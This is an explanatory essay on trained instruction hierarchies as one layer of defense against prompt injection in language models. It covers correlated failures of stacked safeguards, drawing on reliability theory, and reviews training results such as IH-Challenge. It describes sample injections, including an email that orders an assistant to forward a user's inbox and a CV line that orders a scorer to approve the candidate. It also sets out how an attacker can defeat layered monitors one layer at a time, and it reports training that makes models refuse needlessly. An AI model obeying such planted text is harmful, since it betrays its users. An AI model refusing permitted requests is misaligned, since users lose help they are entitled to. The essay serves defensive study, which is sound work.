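# Trained Instruction Hierarchies as One Layer of Defense in Depth

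## What a trained instruction hierarchy is and what the layering argument claims

A trained instruction hierarchy is a language model's learned tendency to follow the higher-ranked source when instructions conflict. The model's provider ranks highest, followed by the developer who builds an application on the model, the person who uses the application, and finally the web pages, files and emails the model reads. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), the OpenAI paper that introduced the idea, starts with the example of an email assistant that can read, send and forward messages. A user asks to see the latest email, which mentions a meeting and then contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outside address. The assistant complies. The sender needed only the user's email address, not a password or access to the user's machine.

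Training a model to rank its sources makes this outcome rarer but does not rule it out. The companies that do the training acknowledge this and defend it as one protection among several.

### One stream of text, four ranks

The assistant's mistake stems from how language models process text. A model takes in one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the tokens that should follow. The application builds that sequence by joining the developer's instructions, the user's request, the model's earlier replies, and the text of the fetched email. Special tokens mark where one message stops and the next begins, but the model uses the same mechanism to process a stranger's sentence and the developer's.

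In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C contrasts this with SQL databases, where attackers used to insert commands through web forms in much the same way. Programmers fixed that problem with parameterised queries, which pass the visitor's text to the database in a form it can never run as a command. A language model has no equivalent, because inside it there is "only ever 'next token'".

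The remedy that Wallace and colleagues proposed was to give each kind of message a privilege level, as operating systems do with programs. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a later OpenAI paper that presents a set of training tasks for the purpose, use four ranks: system, developer, user, tool. System messages come from the model's provider and carry its general rules. Developer messages come from whoever built the application, and user messages from the person typing. Tool messages hold whatever an outside program returned, such as search results or the email in the example. (The 2024 paper had no separate developer rank, and there the application's builder wrote the system message.)

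OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, puts a "root" level of fixed rules above the system level and a level of easily overridden guidelines below the user. It gives tool output no authority unless a higher-ranked instruction delegates some. This is stricter than ranking tools last, because a model can still follow instructions from the lowest rank when no higher-ranked instruction conflicts with them. Hierarchies this fine-grained also go beyond the published training methods. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which proposes a five-level scheme, found none with more than three or four levels.

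In all of these schemes, the application labels each message with a role, and the model accepts the label as given. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) concludes that correct labeling is therefore a security requirement. An application that labels a web page with the user's role gives the page the user's authority, and the better the model has learned the hierarchy, the more reliably it will obey instructions in the page.

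### The rule for conflicts

Guo and colleagues state the rule as a set of acceptable responses that shrinks rank by rank. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the set of responses that satisfy the role in position i, counting from the top. Then:

- Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if some response lies in both sets;
- Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, if none does.

A lower-ranked instruction can therefore narrow what its superiors have left open. If it would leave nothing, the model ignores it.

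OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026), the company's announcement of the same work, uses a math tutor as an example. Suppose the system message forbids abusive language, which leaves all civil responses. The developer's message tells the tutor to help without giving away the answer, which leaves civil responses made of hints. The user then presents a quadratic equation and asks for just the answer. No response can be both a hint and the bare answer, so the tutor disregards that demand and suggests factoring. A request for hints in Spanish would have fit within the remaining set, and the tutor should have honored it. A model that ignored all lower-priority instructions would resist injection very well but be close to useless.

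The formula simplifies the behavior it describes. Each role contributes a single set, so, read literally, a user who asks for Spanish and for the bare answer in one message would lose both requests. Guo and colleagues explain that only the conflicting instructions are dropped. The email assistant example shows a larger problem. A response that shows the user the latest email and also forwards the inbox satisfies both the user's request and the intruder's order, so the two sets overlap and, on a literal reading, the order stands.

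The user never typed the condition that excludes it, which is that showing an email does not permit giving away the rest. Wallace and colleagues close the gap by counting an instruction as "misaligned" even when it is only orthogonal to the higher-ranked one, as when a user asks a car-sales bot about the Navier–Stokes equation. For training, they also treated every instruction found in a web page or tool result as misaligned. The *Model Spec* has the same effect by giving tool output no authority. In practice, much depends on the model's judgment of what the higher ranks would have accepted, and a capable attacker tries to influence that judgment. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. It looked like a routine follow-up on an office project and presented the transfer of an employee's details as a step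 the assistant already had permission to take. With one particular user request, the attack worked in half of the tests.

### Why training does not enforce the ranks

Training adjusts a model's weights so that, given the role markers, responses that respect the ranks become more probable. The trained model has no mechanism that checks a response against the ranks and blocks violations. *When Context Gets Root* says that part of the tendency to respect the ranks arises unintentionally, because the conversation logs in modern training data mostly show models following their system prompts, and a model learns the pattern. Even a strong tendency can fail on text unlike anything in training.

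There is little dispute that training a model to follow an instruction hierarchy does not guarantee protection against prompt injection. David C describes such training as an attempt to overlay the ideas of "instruction" and "data" on a technology that does not distinguish them. Wallace and colleagues call their trained models "likely still vulnerable to powerful adversarial attacks". OpenAI wrote in a December 2025 post that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

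### Injections, attackers and layers

Prompt injection is text that gets a model to follow instructions its operator or user did not authorize. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* applies the term only when a third party, neither the user nor the AI, misleads the model. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks, also includes user input, whether or not the user meant harm. The broader definition suits a hierarchy that ranks developers above users and users above web pages.

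An injection is direct when the user types it and indirect when it arrives in content that the model reads, like the email about the ten o'clock meeting. A jailbreak is an attempt to get around the safety behavior a model learned in training, and it may not contradict any earlier message in the conversation. But if the provider writes its safety policy into the system message, a jailbreak conflicts with a higher-ranked instruction, so training on the instruction hierarchy applies to it too.

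Prompt injection can happen by accident, without an attacker. In *Accidental prompt injection against RAG applications*, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) describes a demonstration chatbot that answered questions about his software. It used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which meant that it searched the documentation for the passages closest to each question and pasted them into the prompt. When asked about the meaning of life, the chatbot replied as a witty gerbil. A similarity search returns the closest match even when nothing is relevant, and here it had returned release notes containing a sample command that told a model to pretend to be a gerbil. Manuals, recipes and meeting notes are full of imperative sentences, so an assistant that reads many documents will meet many instructions that nobody meant for it.

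The most important distinction among deliberate attackers, for interpreting the evidence, is between casual and adaptive ones. A casual attacker tries known or obvious attacks without tuning them to the target. OpenAI's example of an early attack in this style is a Wikipedia article edited to include commands for visiting AI agents. An adaptive attacker watches how the defense behaves and revises the attack accordingly. A test that replays a fixed list of attacks measures resistance to casual attackers and may reveal very little about resistance to adaptive ones.

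Protections also come in two kinds. In a model-based layer, a trained neural network makes the decision. Examples are the hierarchy itself, a classifier that screens incoming emails, and a second language model that reviews the assistant's replies. An external control operates outside the model, through ordinary software or a person. Examples are a rule that the forwarding function accepts only addresses inside the company, a sandbox that limits what a program can access, and a prompt that asks the user to approve each transfer. David C relays a design principle from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An assistant reading mail from strangers would then lose the power to forward the inbox, regardless of how the emails had influenced it.

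### The layering argument

In security engineering, defense in depth means arranging several protections so that harm requires all of them to fail. James Reason's Swiss-cheese model pictures the protections as slices whose holes must line up for harm to get through. Wallace and colleagues described their training as complementary to measures such as asking users to approve an action. OpenAI gives a more concrete account for ChatGPT, in which training is supposed to make the agent refuse an attack. If the agent complies anyway, a mechanism named Safe Url is meant to detect that information from the conversation is about to go to a third party. It then either asks the user to confirm or blocks the transfer. Arrangements like this rest on three separate claims about what the trained hierarchy contributes, and evidence for one does not establish the others.

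One claim is that trained precedence stops casual and accidental injection. Text that nobody tuned to the model should be the easiest to resist, and it is presumably also the most common. OpenAI reports that most of the data-theft attempts it knows of against ChatGPT fail because safety training causes the agent to refuse. But this is a vendor's account of its own product, it gives no counts, and it cannot include thefts that nobody noticed. Safety training also covers more than the hierarchy. Still, the claim is modest because it requires only that a trained model resist text that was not built to defeat it.

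Proponents also claim that the training makes deliberate attacks harder. They concede that a determined attacker may get through, but argue that success will take more attempts or more skill. Willison responded in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, a note he published within days of the paper of that name. He argued that "improved" is not good enough against an adversary, because a lower chance of finding an exploit only makes the attacker try harder until something works. His point is decisive where attempts are free and a single success is ruinous, but weaker where attempts cost money or leave traces. David C observes that an attacker will probably have to refine an attack, and that failed tool calls can reveal the attacker early. A model that forces fifty attempts instead of five gives a monitoring team more to notice, provided that the attacker makes those attempts on the live system and has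 not rehearsed them on a private copy of the same model.

The remaining claim is that the hierarchy covers cases external controls miss. Permissions and sandboxes restrict actions, but many injections involve no forbidden action. Wallace and colleagues tested a translation application whose input contained an order to output a fixed phrase instead. The model without hierarchy training printed the phrase, while the trained one correctly translated the order into Spanish. David C imagines a recruiter's system that scores job applications, and a candidate who hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it. The system is allowed to produce scores, so a permission check wouldn't block a false one. The gerbil example is the same, except that nobody intends harm. A person who reread every CV would catch the false score, but the recruiter would then have little need for the system.

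David C does not deny that training helps. Under the heading "Make it harder," he lists measures that make a model less likely to obey planted text, but he wants designers to put more of their effort into safeguards that contain no language model. He adds that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

The main objection to the argument is that a single attack may pass every layer. If the layers behind the trained model are also language models, a text that misleads one of them may mislead the rest.

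The developers' own papers partly support the objection. The output monitor that Guo and colleagues added to their trained model was the same model, reading the conversation again with different instructions. It still lowered the success rate of adaptive attackers, so a second layer can help even when it shares an origin with the first. OpenAI says that classifiers that screen an agent's inputs usually miss fully developed attacks, because detecting one is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. By contrast, if ordinary software limits refunds, it will pay no more than the limit even when an attacker talks a customer-service agent into offering more.

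## The probability of several layers failing at once

The usual argument for stacking protections multiplies their failure rates. If a trained model obeys one malicious email in ten, and a classifier screening the emails also misses one in ten, then one in a hundred should get past both. That figure is right only if the emails that fool the model are no harder for the classifier than the rest. Engineers who wanted very reliable software for flight control and missile defense faced the same problem in the 1980s, and much of the theory that researchers now apply to language models comes from their work. But they were concerned with accidents, and some of the calculations change when someone is attacking the system.

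### Slices with holes

The psychologist James Reason (2000) explained his Swiss-cheese model to doctors in *Human error*. Each slice is a layer of defense, and its holes are weaknesses. In a hospital or a power plant, some slices are engineered, such as alarms and automatic shutdowns, some are people, such as surgeons and control room operators, and some are procedures. The holes keep opening, closing and moving, and an accident usually happens only when many of them line up for a moment.

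Reason did not assign probabilities in his Swiss cheese model. Multiplying the layers' failure probabilities assumes that the holes move at random and independently of one another, and some readers of the model have taken at least the randomness for granted. For example, *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, a later paper on the metaphor, describes the holes as opening and closing at random and lining up by chance.

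Reason wrote that mishaps are "far from being random" and tend to fall into recurrent patterns, because the same circumstances provoke similar errors in different people. In his Swiss cheese model, the holes in each layer of defense have two sources. Active failures are the unsafe acts of people in direct contact with the system. Latent conditions are weaknesses that designers and managers built in earlier, such as understaffing or unworkable procedures, and that may lie dormant for years. Either source can open holes in several layers at once. At Chernobyl, for example, the operators switched off one safety system after another. An application that labels fetched web pages as user messages would be a latent condition, and it would weaken both the trained model and any monitor that relied on the same labels.

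The probability that several layers fail at once depends on how closely their failures coincide. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, work out the two extremes for ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time, assuming that harm requires all ten to fail. If the failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail together is one in ten billion. If the techniques always fail together, that probability is 10%, and nine of the ten add no protection. A single technique with a 1% failure rate would then be ten times safer than all ten combined.

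### A comparison without measurements

Dung and Mai then compare seven methods for aligning highly capable AI systems to see where real techniques lie between those extremes. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs and training favors the outputs they prefer. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback replaces the human raters with a model. In weak-to-strong generalization, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger system. In debate, two models argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering finds patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and alters them. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task among weaker AIs, and training then condenses their combined skill into a new model. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains observations and answers questions but pursues no goals.

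Against each method they check seven failure modes, by which they mean conditions that give the method a non-negligible chance of failing:

- developers refuse to accept the cost or the loss of performance that safety requires;
- capabilities grow to extreme levels or jump suddenly;
- models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned;
- AI systems collude;
- training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave broadly;
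- judging an answer is not much easier than producing one;
- good behavior learned in training carries over to new situations in dangerous ways.

Dung and Mai find the most overlap among the methods that are easiest to adopt. Learning from AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalization have the same six failure modes, and learning from human feedback has five of those six. All three adjust a pretrained model in similar ways, so a condition that makes one fail is likely to cause problems for the others. Debate and representation engineering are a better pair because the only failure mode that clearly affects both is dangerous generalization, which affects every method Dung and Mai list except Scientist AI.

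An analysis like this can give a reason to expect joint failure before anyone has built the stack, and it can suggest which pairs of methods to test. For catastrophes that nobody can stage as an experiment, it may be the only evidence available in advance. But it cannot provide a joint miss rate. Two methods that share six failure modes could still fail on different occasions, and two that share only one would fail together constantly if that condition were common. The entries are also judgments, and the paper's text and table do not always agree. In the text, iterated amplification is described as possibly prone to deception and collusion, but the table marks it as prone to neither. The paper describes the analysis as "highly exploratory and uncertain".

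The comparison also leaves out most of the layers in a defense against prompt injection. Dung and Mai set aside monitoring and other measures that limit harm from an imperfect model, and they do not discuss instruction hierarchies. But hierarchy training resembles the methods with the most overlap, since it also adjusts a pretrained model and depends on the training generalizing to text the model has not seen.

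### The correlation between two layers

For two layers that judge the same input, one number measures how far their failures coincide. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, a study of defenses against jailbreaks, give the identity:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two layers' individual miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. The formula follows from scoring each layer 1 when it misses an attack and 0 when it stops one. The product of the two scores is 1 only when both layers miss, so the average product is the joint miss rate. The average of a product equals the product of the averages, p₁p₂, plus the covariance. The covariance is ρ times the product of the two standard deviations. A score that equals 1 with probability p, and 0 otherwise, has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)).

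If two layers each miss 10% of attacks, the square root is 0.09 and the joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.09ρ. The layers in the table below are a screening classifier and the trained model behind it.

| Correlation ρ | Attacks that pass both | Share of the classifier's misses that the model stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 81% |
| 0.43 | 4.9% | 51% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

The value 0.43 is realistic for layers built from language models. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) reports it as the median correlation between pairs of models judging the same agent actions. At that correlation, the two layers together let through almost five times as many attacks as multiplying their failure rates predicts, but still only half as many as one layer would. The model stops 90% of attacks on its own but only about half of those that get past the classifier, because the classifier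 has already removed most of the easy ones.

Correlation between failures weakens the case for a second layer, but the layer still helps if it stops anything the first one misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed give the gain as p₁, the first layer's failure probability, times the share of those failures that the second layer stops.

Multiplying the layers' miss rates underestimates joint misses by a larger factor as the layers improve, if the correlation stays the same. Suppose each layer misses 1% of attacks instead of 10%, and ρ is 0.1. Independence predicts a joint miss rate of 1 in 10,000, but the identity gives about 11 in 10,000. With 10% miss rates, the same correlation gave a joint rate less than twice the predicted one. A developer who improves both layers and multiplies their new miss rates will therefore overstate the improvement, unless the correlation has also fallen.

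A layer's own accuracy can also be a poor guide to what it adds. If a classifier misses 10% of attacks, adding a layer that misses 5%, all of them attacks the classifier also misses, lowers the joint miss rate to 5%. Adding an independent layer that misses 20% lowers it to 2%. The independent layer is the better addition even though it misses four times as many attacks, which is why Dung and Mai want researchers to favor techniques with unusual weaknesses over techniques that are just less likely to fail.

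The identity describes layers working in parallel on the same input, as Alotaibi and Ahmed point out, but a deployed stack usually runs its layers in sequence. A layer that rewrites a prompt or adds a warning changes what the next layer receives. The correlation ρ can also be low even when every miss of one layer is also a miss of the other, because two layers with different miss rates cannot reach a correlation of 1. If one layer misses 1% of attacks, the other misses 10%, and the worse layer misses everything the better one does, the worse layer adds nothing, but ρ is only about 0.30.

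Each extra layer can also block legitimate requests. Ten independent layers that each wrongly block 1% of legitimate requests will together block almost 10% of them. Correlation helps the user here, because layers that block the same legitimate requests block fewer in total.

### Why separately built parts fail together

The correlation measures how often two layers fail together but does not explain why. One might expect layers from different teams, with different code and training data, to fail independently. N-version programming was based on the same hope. Several teams write the same program from one specification, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority answer wins. An overview of this research by City St George's, University of London, attributes the interest in it to the need for extremely reliable software in some uses, which engineers could not achieve by testing and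 repairing a single program.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a NASA memorandum, showed why separate development is not enough. For each possible input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of programmers whose version would fail on it. This is a measure of how hard the input is. Now draw two programmers at random, so that neither choice influences the other. On input x, both versions fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs the software will meet gives:

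probability that both fail = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

Multiplying the average failure probabilities gives the squared average. The variance is zero only if every input that arises is equally hard. Otherwise, versions from the same population of programmers fail together more often on average than they would if their failures were independent, even though no programmer copied another.

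Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with coins. Two similar coins each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. Someone picks the condition at random and tosses both. Each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time, rather than the 25% expected if they were independent. The increase comes from the shared condition, since neither coin affects the other.

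Two layers are much more likely to fail together when a few attacks are very hard to stop. Suppose that 90% of attacks each have a 1% chance of getting past a layer of a given design, and the other 10% each have a 91% chance. The layer's average miss rate is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.91, or 10%. Two layers of this design that fail independently on any given attack both miss 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.91², or 8.3%, of attacks. Nearly all of those joint misses come from the 10% of attacks that are hard to stop.

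More layers of the same kind hardly help, because each one stops only 9% of the hard attacks that reach it. Ten of them would still miss 3.9% of attacks, compared with one in ten billion in Dung and Mai's independent case, even though each layer on its own misses 10% in both cases.

An engineer therefore cannot infer independence from a low failure rate. Eckhardt and Lee stress that the variance of difficulty across inputs measures the departure from independence. They had no data on how difficulty varied in real software, so they used distributions they thought plausible. In one, almost 99% of inputs caused no version to fail, and a typical version failed twice in ten thousand runs. Majority voting among five versions reduced the failure rate by a factor of about a hundred, compared with more than a hundred thousand under independence. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion would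 have required seventeen versions, rather than the five predicted by the independence model.

When several versions of a program decide by majority vote, adding versions makes a wrong result more likely on any input that more than half of programmers would get wrong. A security stack avoids this danger if any one layer can block an attack, because an extra layer working in parallel cannot increase the number of missed attacks.

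The theorem concerns averages over all the pairs that a population could produce. A particular pair may do better than average, and Eckhardt and Lee note that two versions could even fail on entirely separate inputs. Finding out how a particular stack performs therefore requires testing that stack.

### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

An experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), made coincident failure hard to dismiss. Nine students at Virginia and eighteen at Irvine each wrote the same program, which read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. An earlier experiment had already exposed ambiguities in the specification. The experimenters told the students not to discuss the work with one another and took questions by email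 so that nobody would get an informal hint.

Each program then had to pass a different set of 200 randomly generated tests, because a common set would have filtered out the same faults from all of them. The researchers ran the 27 programs that passed on one million more random cases and compared their outputs with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

Six of the programs never failed, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, and the worst was right on 99%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. Multiplying the separate failure rates, which assumes independence, gives an expected count of about 126. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

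In the preliminary analysis, every common fault appeared in programs from both universities, so the faults did not come from a shared classroom. The most experienced real-time programmer, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several of the same faults as others. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but can fail when a computer rounds. When checking whether three points lie on a line, more than one programmer forgot that the angle between them can be 180 degrees as well as zero.

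That last mistake shows that a correlation can understate how much failures overlap. It caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another. The first program failed every time the second did, yet the correlation between the two sets of failures is only 0.40.

Knight and Leveson offer several explanations. One is that some parts of any problem are harder than others and lead different programmers to the same errors, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. Another is that compilers and tests catch the random slips first, so the remaining faults are mostly common misunderstandings. Similarly, if several AI developers test their layers against the same public lists of attacks and fix the failures, the remaining attacks may be the ones that all the layers miss.

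The experiment covered one problem, short programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and programmers who were mostly near the start of their careers. The researchers concluded that nobody should calculate the reliability of a multi-version system by assuming that the versions fail independently. They did not claim that the result would extend to other software or that multiple versions are useless. The experiment gives no direct evidence about the size of the effect in language models, but it shows that separate authorship does not guarantee independent failures.

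### Methods with different hard cases

Eckhardt and Lee's result depends on drawing all the versions from one population, so that an input which is hard for one is equally hard for the others. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller dropped that condition in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software* (1989). They let different development methods have different difficulty functions, θ_A and θ_B. The probability that a version from each method fails on the same input then becomes:

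probability that both fail = (average of θ_A)(average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. This happens when the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and the two then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

If the two layers in the earlier example were each weak against a different tenth of the attacks, with no overlap, 80% of attacks would be easy for both layers to catch and 20% would be hard for exactly one. The joint miss rate would be 0.8 × 0.01² + 0.2 × 0.91 × 0.01, or about 0.19%, although each layer would still miss 10% of attacks by itself. The joint rate would be 1% if the layers failed independently, and 8.3% if they had the same hard cases.

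In theory, a trained hierarchy and external controls are worth combining because they are weak in different cases, as the examples of the forwarded inbox and the doctored CV suggested.

The descriptions of two layers do not establish whether they have different weaknesses. A classifier from one company and a model from another may appear to use different methods but still perform poorly on the same texts. Two pieces of ordinary software can also share a weakness, for instance if both read a list of trusted addresses that an attacker has edited.

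### An attacker looks for the holes

The averages so far assume a fixed mix of attacks, but an attacker can choose the input and will prefer whatever works. In an accident, nobody chooses the input, and *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* accordingly describes Reason's model as drawing attention to randomness "as opposed to deliberate action".

Having layers with different hard cases matters even more against an attacker who can choose the hardest attacks than against a varied stream of attacks. If the two layers share their hard cases, a varied stream gets past both 8.3% of the time, but an attacker who has learned which attacks belong to the hard tenth will send only those and get past both 83% of the time. If the layers have different hard cases, the best available attack is hard for one layer and easy for the other, and it gets past both less than 1% of the time.

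Attackers act on purpose, so using probability in this setting needs some defense. In *Redundancy and diversity in security*, Littlewood and Strigini (2004) apply the reliability models to computer security. They argue that a probabilistic approach is valid there and that some of the basic insights carry over, including the importance of how far layers depend on one another. The defender does not know which attacks will come, and the attacker does not know which will succeed, so both still face uncertainty that probabilities can describe. The source of the dependence changes, however, because the common cause of failure is now the adversary, according to Alotaibi and Ahmed's summary of the paper.

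Attackers may also need far fewer attempts if they can tell which layer blocked each one, even when the layers have nothing in common. Suppose that a classifier and a trained model each admit 1 attempt in 100, independently. An attacker who sees only whether the whole attack worked needs 100 × 100, or 10,000, attempts on average. An attacker who can tell which layer blocked each attempt can vary the text until something gets past the classifier, which takes about 100 attempts, then keep that part and vary the rest until the model obeys, which takes about 100 more. The attempts add up to about 200 instead of multiplying to 10,000. With three such layers, the total would be about 300 instead of a million.

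The lower figure depends on several assumptions:

- Each attempt has the same 1% chance against a layer, whatever came before. An attacker who learns from near misses would need fewer attempts.
- The attacker can tell the layers' refusals apart. A stack that returns the same message and takes the same time whichever layer objects gives less away.
- The layers stay as they are during the search and respond the same way to the same text. Many models choose their words partly at random, so a text that passed once may fail the next time.
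- The attacker can change the part aimed at the model without spoiling the part that got past the classifier.
- Nobody notices the failures and locks the attacker out.

The number of attempts the attack really takes, between 200 and 10,000, depends largely on the fourth assumption. If half of the changes to the text make the classifier block it, the second stage takes about 200 attempts and the whole attack about 300. If 99 changes in 100 do, the attack takes about 10,000. This fraction depends on the layers and the attack, and researchers have to measure it by attacking assembled systems because no theory can supply it. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite McKenzie and colleagues (2026), who defeated a pipeline of safeguards by breaking its stages in sequence, so the shorter search is possible at least sometimes.

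A shared weakness reduces the protection further. If any text that gets past the classifier also gets past the model, 100 attempts are enough to get past both. Alotaibi and Ahmed trace this point to Biggio, Fumera and Roli, who studied systems that combine several classifiers. They found that an attacker who targets a property shared by all the classifiers can defeat the whole system with the effort needed to defeat one.

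| Two layers that each admit 1 attempt in 100 | Average attempts needed |
|---|---|
| Independent failures; attacker sees only the final outcome | 10,000 |
| Independent failures; attacker sees which layer blocked and can keep what worked | about 200 |
| Every text that passes one layer passes the other | 100 |

Defenders of layering can reply that even in the unfavorable case, a second layer doubles the number of attempts an attacker needs, from one hundred to two hundred. This helps little where attempts are free, the case in which Willison's objection is strongest, but it helps more where failures leave traces. Suppose that each failed attempt carries a 1% chance that a monitoring team notices and shuts the attacker out. Against a single layer, the attacker has about an even chance of succeeding first. Against two layers that can be searched one at a time, the chance falls to about one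 in four. If the attacker cannot tell which layer stopped an attempt, it falls to about one in a hundred, so hiding that information helps the defender far more than the second layer does on its own.

These odds do not apply to an attacker who first practices on a private copy of the defenses. Such a copy is easy to set up if the model is widely available or the classifier can be downloaded. A company's own rules and permissions are harder to copy, although an attacker may be able to guess them.

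The calculation also assumes that the attack can get through every layer. If a limit on where email can be sent is correctly enforced, repeated attempts to send it elsewhere will all fail, so the attacker has to find a fault in the enforcement or settle for a different kind of harm.

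## Tests against fixed attacks and accidental conflicts

A fixed attack set is a list of attacks written before the test begins. The tester runs each attack against the model and measures the share that fail, which papers on instruction hierarchies call "robustness". Nobody changes an attack after seeing how the model responds, so the score estimates how well the model would resist casual attackers. The estimate is accurate only if the list closely resembles what those attackers send.

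Fixed attack sets let researchers test two models on identical inputs, and most of the before-and-after figures for hierarchy training come from them. They are less useful for judging accidental injection, because attacks written to cause trouble look different from a stray line in a manual.

### The training data of 2024

Wallace and colleagues needed examples of instructions that a model should follow and ones it should ignore. For the first kind, a language model wrote requests with several parts, such as asking for a twenty-line poem in Spanish, and split them up. The researchers placed the parts at different ranks, then trained the model to answer as if the whole request had come in the system message. They called this context synthesis. For the second kind, which they called context ignorance, they trained the model to give the answer it would have given if it had never seen the lower-ranked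 instruction.

For translation and summarization, the researchers varied the method, assuming that a text to be translated never contains a legitimate instruction to the translator. They told a model to treat everything in the text as data, collected its answers, and discarded those in which the injection had worked anyway. Then they trained on the remaining answers with that instruction removed. For web browsing, they used reinforcement learning to train an attacker model, which was rewarded whenever text it inserted into search results misled the base model. The training target was the answer to the clean search results.

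The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on this data and compared it with a copy fine-tuned only on general tasks. Robustness rose on all the main tests, with the largest gain, 63%, against attempts to extract the system message. The researchers had held some attacks out of training, including jailbreaks and injections through tools other than the browser, and robustness to these rose by up to 34%. So the model had learned more than a list of phrases, although the held-out tool injections came from the same attacker model as the training examples. A system message that only explained the ranks worked far less well than the training did.

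The trained model also ignored or refused some requests it should have honored. It did worse than the comparison model on harmless questions about its system message and on harmless requests worded like known jailbreaks. Wallace and colleagues built both tests to catch this fault and expected no noticeable loss in ordinary use. GPT-3.5 Turbo is long out of date, so its scores are now mainly of historical interest.

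### How IH-Challenge works

Guo and colleagues replaced worked examples with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries an answer and is rewarded if it is right. They saw three ways this could go wrong. A model might fail a task because the task is hard, which teaches it nothing about which instructions take priority. A second language model acting as judge might reward wrong answers. And a model might learn that refusing everything gets a high score.

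To address the first problem, they kept the tasks almost trivial. In one, a higher-ranked message requires the response to include the word "kiwi". In another, the response must be valid JSON, a standard data format. Harder tasks combine two to six such rules, or ask the model to find the last city named in a message and print it in an exact format. Any model that gives priority to the higher-ranked message can do these tasks, so a model that fails probably didn't give it priority.

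For the second problem, each task comes with a short Python program that grades the response. A language model drafted each task with its grader and sample responses that should pass or fail. The researchers kept only the tasks whose grader sorted the samples correctly, then reviewed those by hand. The grader checks only the higher-ranked rule, so it stays valid whatever the lower-ranked message contains. The training set has no jailbreaks because no short program can reliably check whether an answer about a dangerous subject goes too far.

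The lower-ranked message starts blank. During training, an attacker model without safety guardrails fills it with text meant to make the model being trained break the rule. The attacker tries a message on the current version of that model, gets the grader's result, and revises the message until it stops or runs out of attempts. The model being trained then answers the final message several times, and the grades determine how its weights change. The attacker's weights stay fixed, but its attacks get harder because it tests them on a model that keeps improving.

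Another group of tasks discourages blanket refusal by including harmless requests that the attacker has rewritten to look forbidden. For example, the higher-ranked message might contain a password marked as not confidential. A user then asks for the password, and the model fails if it refuses.

Guo and colleagues measured what this group contributes by training a model without it. Average robustness rose slightly, from 0.941 to 0.957. But the score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 0.950 to 0.831, and helpfulness on safety-related conversations fell from 0.773 to 0.613, so a developer who looked only at robustness would have chosen the worse model.

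### GPT-5-Mini before and after

The researchers trained GPT-5-Mini, a smaller OpenAI model, on a mix of these tasks and some general ones. Average robustness rose from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 tests, some of which resembled the training tasks. The failure rate fell from 15.9% to 5.9%, a drop of almost two thirds.

| Test (higher is better) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal prompt injection benchmark | 0.44 | 1.00 |
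| CyberSecEval 2 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| System message against user | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Developer against user | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| System message against developer | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Chat win rate against OpenAI's o1 model | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The gains varied widely between tests. The trained model resisted essentially all the injections in the internal benchmark, which are meant to make an agent send malicious emails or do other harm. They resemble one that OpenAI had demonstrated on its Atlas browser. On CyberSecEval 2, a public benchmark that covers both conflicts between ranks and injections in tool output, failures fell from 12% to 9%. The untrained model already did well there, which left less room to improve, but training still removed only a quarter of the failures.

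The model's handling of conflicts between the system message and the developer did not improve. Training apparently strengthened its resistance to users more than its grasp of the whole ranking. This matters little for injection, since outsiders can seldom write a developer message, but it is evidence against the claim that the model now applies the hierarchy at every rank.

The conflict conversations in the table came from people who had attacked earlier OpenAI models. They are realistic in that respect, and they cover much more than words like "kiwi". But attacks that beat one model often depend on its quirks, so some of them may fail on a changed model simply because it is different.

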